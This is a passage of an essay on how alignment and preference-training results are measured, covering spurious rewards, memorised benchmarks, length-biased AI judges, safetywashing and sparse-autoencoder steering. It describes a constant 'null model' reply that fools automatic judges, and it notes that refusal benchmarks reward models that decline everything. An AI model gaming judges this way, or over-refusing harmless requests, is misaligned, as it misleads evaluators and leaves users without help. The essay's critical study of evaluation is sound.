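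Random rewards are harder to explain, because good and bad answers are equally likely to earn them and the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm updates the model several times on the same answers. Once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%, GRPO ignores updates that would push it further and keeps those that would bring it back. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. With random rewards, the average update is proportional to

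$$\begin{cases} +\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \leq \rho \leq 1.2 \\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

A token with a probability of 0.02 gets pushed back down as soon as it exceeds 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token gets pushed up if it falls too far but never gets pushed down. Over time, this favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code.

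Without clipping, random rewards brought no improvement on average, though some runs still improved a lot. The average supports the explanation, but the variation between runs shows that a single run can be misleading. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm without clipping, did not.

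In 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, they make clipping their main explanation and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, recommends random or wrong rewards as a routine control.

This mechanism differs from the survival instinct of offline agents, which comes from training them to avoid actions outside a fixed dataset. In GRPO training, the model writes new answers and clipping strengthens its existing tendencies. An offline agent can learn good behaviour from a constant reward, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from one because every advantage is zero.

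The results also don't carry over directly to preference training. DPO has no clipping, and if the labels are random, its average loss on a pair of answers is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, where training starts, so random labels don't consistently push the model towards either answer under DPO. The model could still memorise the labels in a small dataset or change in other ways, so a random-label control would be worth running.

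### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the Qwen results, that the models had already seen the test problems. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could complete the text word for word and answer the question.

| Model and test | Completed exactly (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
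| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer problems | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, newer problems | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B filled in the missing part of too many MATH-500 problems to have guessed them, so it must have been trained on much of the benchmark. To test whether this explains the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. They trained the model on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

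They conclude that memorisation is the main cause. But the experiment doesn't rule out the other explanation, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty. If the model has no better habit to strengthen on these problems, random rewards would fail there even without memorisation. Shao and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in a familiar problem, which would be impossible if it had only memorised answers.

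Their results on newer competition problems are consistent with either explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Later studies haven't settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies clipping with training problems that don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. But the model could still have memorised the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, so it assumes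 much of the memorisation it sets out to show.

Both explanations imply that the model could already find many of the answers. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given enough attempts, such as 1,024 per problem. A higher first-attempt score is useful to someone who wants a reliable answer, but on these tests it is weak evidence of a new ability.

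### Judges that prefer longer answers

A program can't check whether a reply to a request for advice is good, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it against a reply from a reference model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new model's reply. On AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, models could win more often just by writing longer replies.

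In 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the test fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form, if $p$ is the probability that the new model's reply wins,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{model} + \text{prompt} + \text{length difference}$$

The length-controlled win rate is the average of $p$ over all prompts after setting the last term to zero. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on some prompt, so that the left side is 0.41. If longer replies contribute 0.6 to this value, removing their contribution leaves −0.19, a win rate of about 45%, so the model's apparent lead came entirely from length.

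The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies, from 0.93 to 0.98. This shows that the test orders a broad range of models much as people do. The correlation gives little evidence about whether the test can separate two versions of one model whose win rates differ by a point. The correction also doesn't adjust for other features that might sway a judge, such as confident wording or neat formatting. It can also penalise a method whose replies are longer because they contain more useful information.

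*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that automatic judges can give high scores to a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. The model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Correcting for length didn't help because the reply exploited a different weakness.

The constant reply was a deliberate attack, so it is a different kind of control from a random reward. It proves that a reply can achieve a high win rate without any useful content, but not that ordinary preference training produces such replies. Training could still move a model in that direction if the labels come from a similar judge, because the model learns to produce replies that judge scores highly. Testing a harmless constant reply, such as a polite refusal, would show how highly a judge scores a reply that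 wasn't designed to exploit it.

### Preference tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept using automatic judges after these results, often alongside other tests. In 2025, Yang and colleagues relied on length-adjusted win rates, and their method, RoPO, had a lead far too small to rule out a slight bias toward its style. In 2026, Mahadik and colleagues used some benchmarks that rely on a judge and some that don't.

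Other researchers, such as Li, avoid judges by using tasks with checkable answers. A polished style can't earn points for a wrong answer on these tasks, but they don't measure which replies people prefer.

Using the same judge for every method cancels out the judge's bias only if the methods produce replies of similar length and style. Reporting the average length and both versions of the win rate would let readers see whether a method's lead depends on longer replies. Checking for other biases requires people to compare a sample of the replies without knowing which method produced each one.

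## What counts as evidence that an alignment technique works

A higher score for method A than for method B shows that A makes AI systems better at doing what people intend only if four conditions hold. B must be run about as well as it can be, so that the comparison is fair. The score must depend on what a method learned from preferences. The gap must be larger than chance would produce. And a higher score must mean that the system also behaves more as intended outside the test.

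### How each link can fail

Any of the four can fail while the others hold. When Hejna and Sadigh re-ran the simple reward model on the same labels and datasets, its score rose by 16 points. A method that had beaten the old score by ten points would have had a real lead, but over a badly run baseline.

A test can also reward something other than the ability in question. R-Judge, a safety benchmark, asks models to read records of what an AI agent did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

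$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.690$$

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 real models scored lower than they would have by always giving the same answer, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy would fix such a test, because it averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so a constant answer scores only 0.5. Better tuning or more runs would not fix it.

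A small gap can be due to chance even when the baseline and the test are sound. *MaPPO* (2025) introduces a variant of DPO and reports that an AI judge preferred the variant's answers to DPO's in 52.86% of comparisons, with a standard error of 1.74 points. The 95% interval runs from about 49.5% to 56.3%, which includes a tie at 50%. Comparing a single pair of models on roughly 800 prompts would give a standard error of this size, so the reported figure probably leaves out the variation between training runs.

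A technique can produce a real gain on a refusal benchmark without producing the intended behaviour. These benchmarks present harmful requests and give credit for declining, so a model that declines everything gets full marks. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether models wrongly decline harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models with better refusal scores tend to have worse over-refusal scores. A technique could therefore beat a well-tuned baseline on refusal by a wide margin and still produce a worse assistant.

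### Preference training and its variants

Most of the doubtful comparisons in this field are between variants of preference training. They provide little evidence about whether preference training works at all, because testing that requires a comparison with the same model without preference training.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with human judges. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then produced InstructGPT by training this model further with PPO, using a reward model trained on labellers' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

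Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model trained by imitation in 73.4% (±2 points) of comparisons. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against the original GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labellers who had not produced any training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

This is strong evidence because the baseline is competitive, people judged the outputs, and the difference is far larger than the margin of error. General capability can't easily explain the result, since labellers preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

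The experiment has limits. InstructGPT learned from many more human judgements than the imitating model did, so the result doesn't show that ranking answers is a better use of labellers' time than writing more of them. The labellers were also not the customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers may have misjudged what a customer wanted. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text (21% against 41%), but it was no better on two tests of social bias.

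More recent results show the same contrast between the two claims. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares DPO and a new variant, MMPO, with the supervised model they started from, on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO won 64.5% of comparisons and MMPO 63.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both methods beat the starting model by around eight standard errors, but the gap between them is too small to distinguish from noise. The true gains over the starting model are probably smaller than these figures suggest, because they are the best results over several settings and the judge may favour longer answers. The near-tie is between two methods that both beat the starting model, so it doesn't show that preference training achieves nothing.

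Human evaluation against a different model doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), people compared a specially trained model's replies to customer reviews with GPT-4's. On negative reviews, the trained model won 71.8% of comparisons and GPT-4 won 7.2%. On positive reviews, the trained model won 32.0% and lost 22.7%, and the rest were ties. The training as a whole seems to have helped on negative reviews, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preferences and how much from ordinary training on review replies.

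### Safety scores that follow general capability

Companies report safety scores when they release new models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how much of the improvement in these scores comes from models becoming more capable.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variance, and each model's value on it is its capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher means safer.

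| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
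| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. MT-Bench thus correlates with general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues found high correlations with general capability for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety.

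A developer could raise its MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena score by training a larger model, with no new alignment technique. This directly affects preference research, because both benchmarks measure which answers a judge or a person likes.

The way a score is calculated can be enough to tie it to capability. The Brier score, often used to test whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are

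$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, and a measure of calibration error alone had one of 0.201.

If two techniques start from the same model and leave its accuracy unchanged, a better Brier score means better calibration. A benchmark that correlates with capability across 26 models can therefore still fairly compare two training methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but they doubt that researchers will keep holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

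*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised results on the forum LessWrong about how safety benchmark scores correlate with capability. A reader replied that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader added that a researcher could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with strong safety training. Speaking for himself, adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on which models are included, and suggested calculating them within groups of models trained in similar ways. Another reader noted that correlation ignores the size of the change, so if scores barely differ between weak and strong models, nobody can advertise the difference as progress, however closely it follows capability.

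Small samples are a further problem. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −0.28 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.1, so the GCG result is compatible with no relationship. Among Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those that did better at recognising safe records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random seven-model groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

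Later studies partly confirm Ren and colleagues' findings. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour each correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, behaved more like a reasoning score. Knowing whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge for scoring was a better guide to how similarly they ranked the models than knowing whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

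Other safety tests are largely independent of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities when working as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. This makes the benchmark less open to safetywashing, but random numbers would have no correlation with capability at all, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality.

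Low capability can also make a model look safer than it is. AgentHarm's score falls as an agent completes more of a harmful task, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but it correctly identified only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. Low capability can't fully explain its AgentHarm score, since the equally weak Mistral-Nemo had one of the worse scores. Reporting refusals separately would help to distinguish them from failed attempts.

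### Prompting against sparse autoencoders

Weak or missing baselines are a problem for other alignment techniques too. One of these, steering, changes a language model's internal activity while it writes, for example to make it bring up or avoid a topic. Many researchers hoped to steer models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening a feature should then make the model write about that concept.

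In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with the obvious alternative of asking the model to include a concept in its answer. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. An AI judge gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant answer without the concept scores 0. They tuned each method separately. For steering methods, they chose the strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

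| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's new steering method | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Sparse autoencoders also did badly at detecting whether a text contained a concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.695, while a simple classifier that counts words scored 0.914. When the team used labelled examples to pick the feature for each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

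An automatic system labelled the features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, the autoencoders then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

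This is good evidence that the original test underestimated sparse autoencoders. It is weaker evidence that they match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. They did re-run prompting on the new concepts, and its score also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA's score might have risen too.

They also remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow prompts. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim. Steering has to beat prompting if the claim is that it gives developers a better way to control a model. But a scientist who wants to know whether a feature represents baseball doesn't need that comparison, because it is enough that strengthening the feature makes the model write about baseball.

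### A reporting standard

Five requirements would let readers check most of the chain from score to conclusion.

1. Every method gets the same search budget, and the paper states how many settings were tried and what each trial cost. Otherwise a gap may only show who searched longer. Developers will have tried many versions of their own method before the official search starts, so the final comparison should include datasets they did not use during development.
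2. The table includes the simplest method that could do the job, such as the Markovian reward model, imitation or a prompt. Beating only elaborate rivals doesn't show that the elaboration is needed.
3. A control with a meaningless reward, run with the same algorithm and settings, shows how much of the score needs no preferences. On a benchmark of questions and answers, a constant answer does the same job.
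4. Each score carries its source: copied, re-run with default settings, or re-run after tuning. For copied scores, the paper gives the dataset version, the labels and the number of seeds.
5. Researchers choose settings on one set of seeds and questions and report results on another. This removes the advantage of a lucky run. Jørgensen and Hansen went further, tuning on seven forums and one layer and keeping four forums and another layer for testing.

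These rules cover the baseline, the test's sensitivity and the noise. Showing that the test measures the intended behaviour requires separate evidence, such as blind human comparisons and, for safety benchmarks, the correlation with capability that Ren and colleagues ask for.

### The standard applied to an invented table

A hypothetical paper introduces a preference method called Nova. Its results table compares Nova only with MR. MR scores 62 on a hopping task and 30 in a maze, an average of 46. Nova scores 88 and 52, an average of 70. The abstract reports a 24-point improvement.

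If the same project followed the standard, it would produce the table below. The researchers tried 20 settings for each tuned method. The values after ± are standard deviations over five new seeds.

| Method | Source of the score | Hopping | Maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless reward (better of zero and constant) | Measured | 84 ± 4 | 7 ± 3 | 45.5 |
| Imitation of preferred segments | Measured, tuned | 80 ± 5 | 24 ± 5 | 52.0 |
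| MR | Copied, settings unknown | 62 | 30 | 46.0 |
| MR | Measured, tuned | 86 ± 5 | 41 ± 6 | 63.5 |
| Nova, best scores during the search | Measured | 88 | 52 | 70.0 |
| Nova, new seeds | Measured, tuned | 87 ± 5 | 47 ± 6 | 67.0 |

The copied MR score should have raised suspicion because it is 22 points below the score from a meaningless reward on the hopping task. Replacing it with the tuned score cuts Nova's lead from 24 points to 6.5. Using Nova's results on new seeds cuts it to 3.5.

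The hopping task can't support any claim about preferences, because a policy trained without them scores 84. In the maze, Nova leads tuned MR by 6 points. With five seeds each, the standard error of this difference is $6\sqrt{2/5} \approx 3.8$, and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 15. The team would need about 16 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points.

The new table gives good evidence that preference learning works in the maze, where both Nova and MR score far above the meaningless reward and well above imitation. The original table could not have shown this, although its headline number was much larger. The new table doesn't establish that Nova is better than MR.

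### Objections to a stricter standard

The most obvious objection is the amount of compute required. Wu and colleagues had the resources to test full fine-tuning on only 20 of their 500 concepts, and Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors just to run existing models. However, some requirements take much less compute than others. Stating the source of each score takes none, and a meaningless-reward control adds one more row of training runs. The search takes the most, but sharing results can reduce the amount needed. Other teams can reuse Omi and colleagues' tuned policies and add results to their website. Desai and colleagues released all their scores, so the developer of a new benchmark can test it on a few of the same models and compare.

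The standard could still shut out small groups if reviewers made it an entry requirement. It would be better to require that claims match the evidence. A team that has the resources to test only ten settings and one maze can report that its method beat MR under those conditions, and leave claims about preference learning in general to larger studies. Small groups can also do valuable critical work. For example, Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, tested up to 22 models through commercial interfaces.

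A harder objection is that strict comparisons discourage new ideas, because a new method often loses to an older one that many people have spent years improving. Sparse autoencoders looked hopeless as a steering tool in early 2025 and considerably better a year later, after researchers relabelled the features. The standard requires only accurate reporting, and a paper can report a loss and still explain why the idea deserves more work. But reviewers tend to reward wins, so strict comparisons can still discourage new ideas until conferences accept such papers.

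Re-runs can also be careless, and critics, like developers, have an incentive to report striking results. Comparing a re-run with published scores can reveal mistakes. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, an established evaluation project. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others the average was only 0.25, probably because the prompts contained no worked examples and the models answered in the wrong format. Desai and colleagues left those four out of the analysis. Critics who find a large gap should likewise print both scores, look for the cause, and let the original developers suggest better settings before publication.
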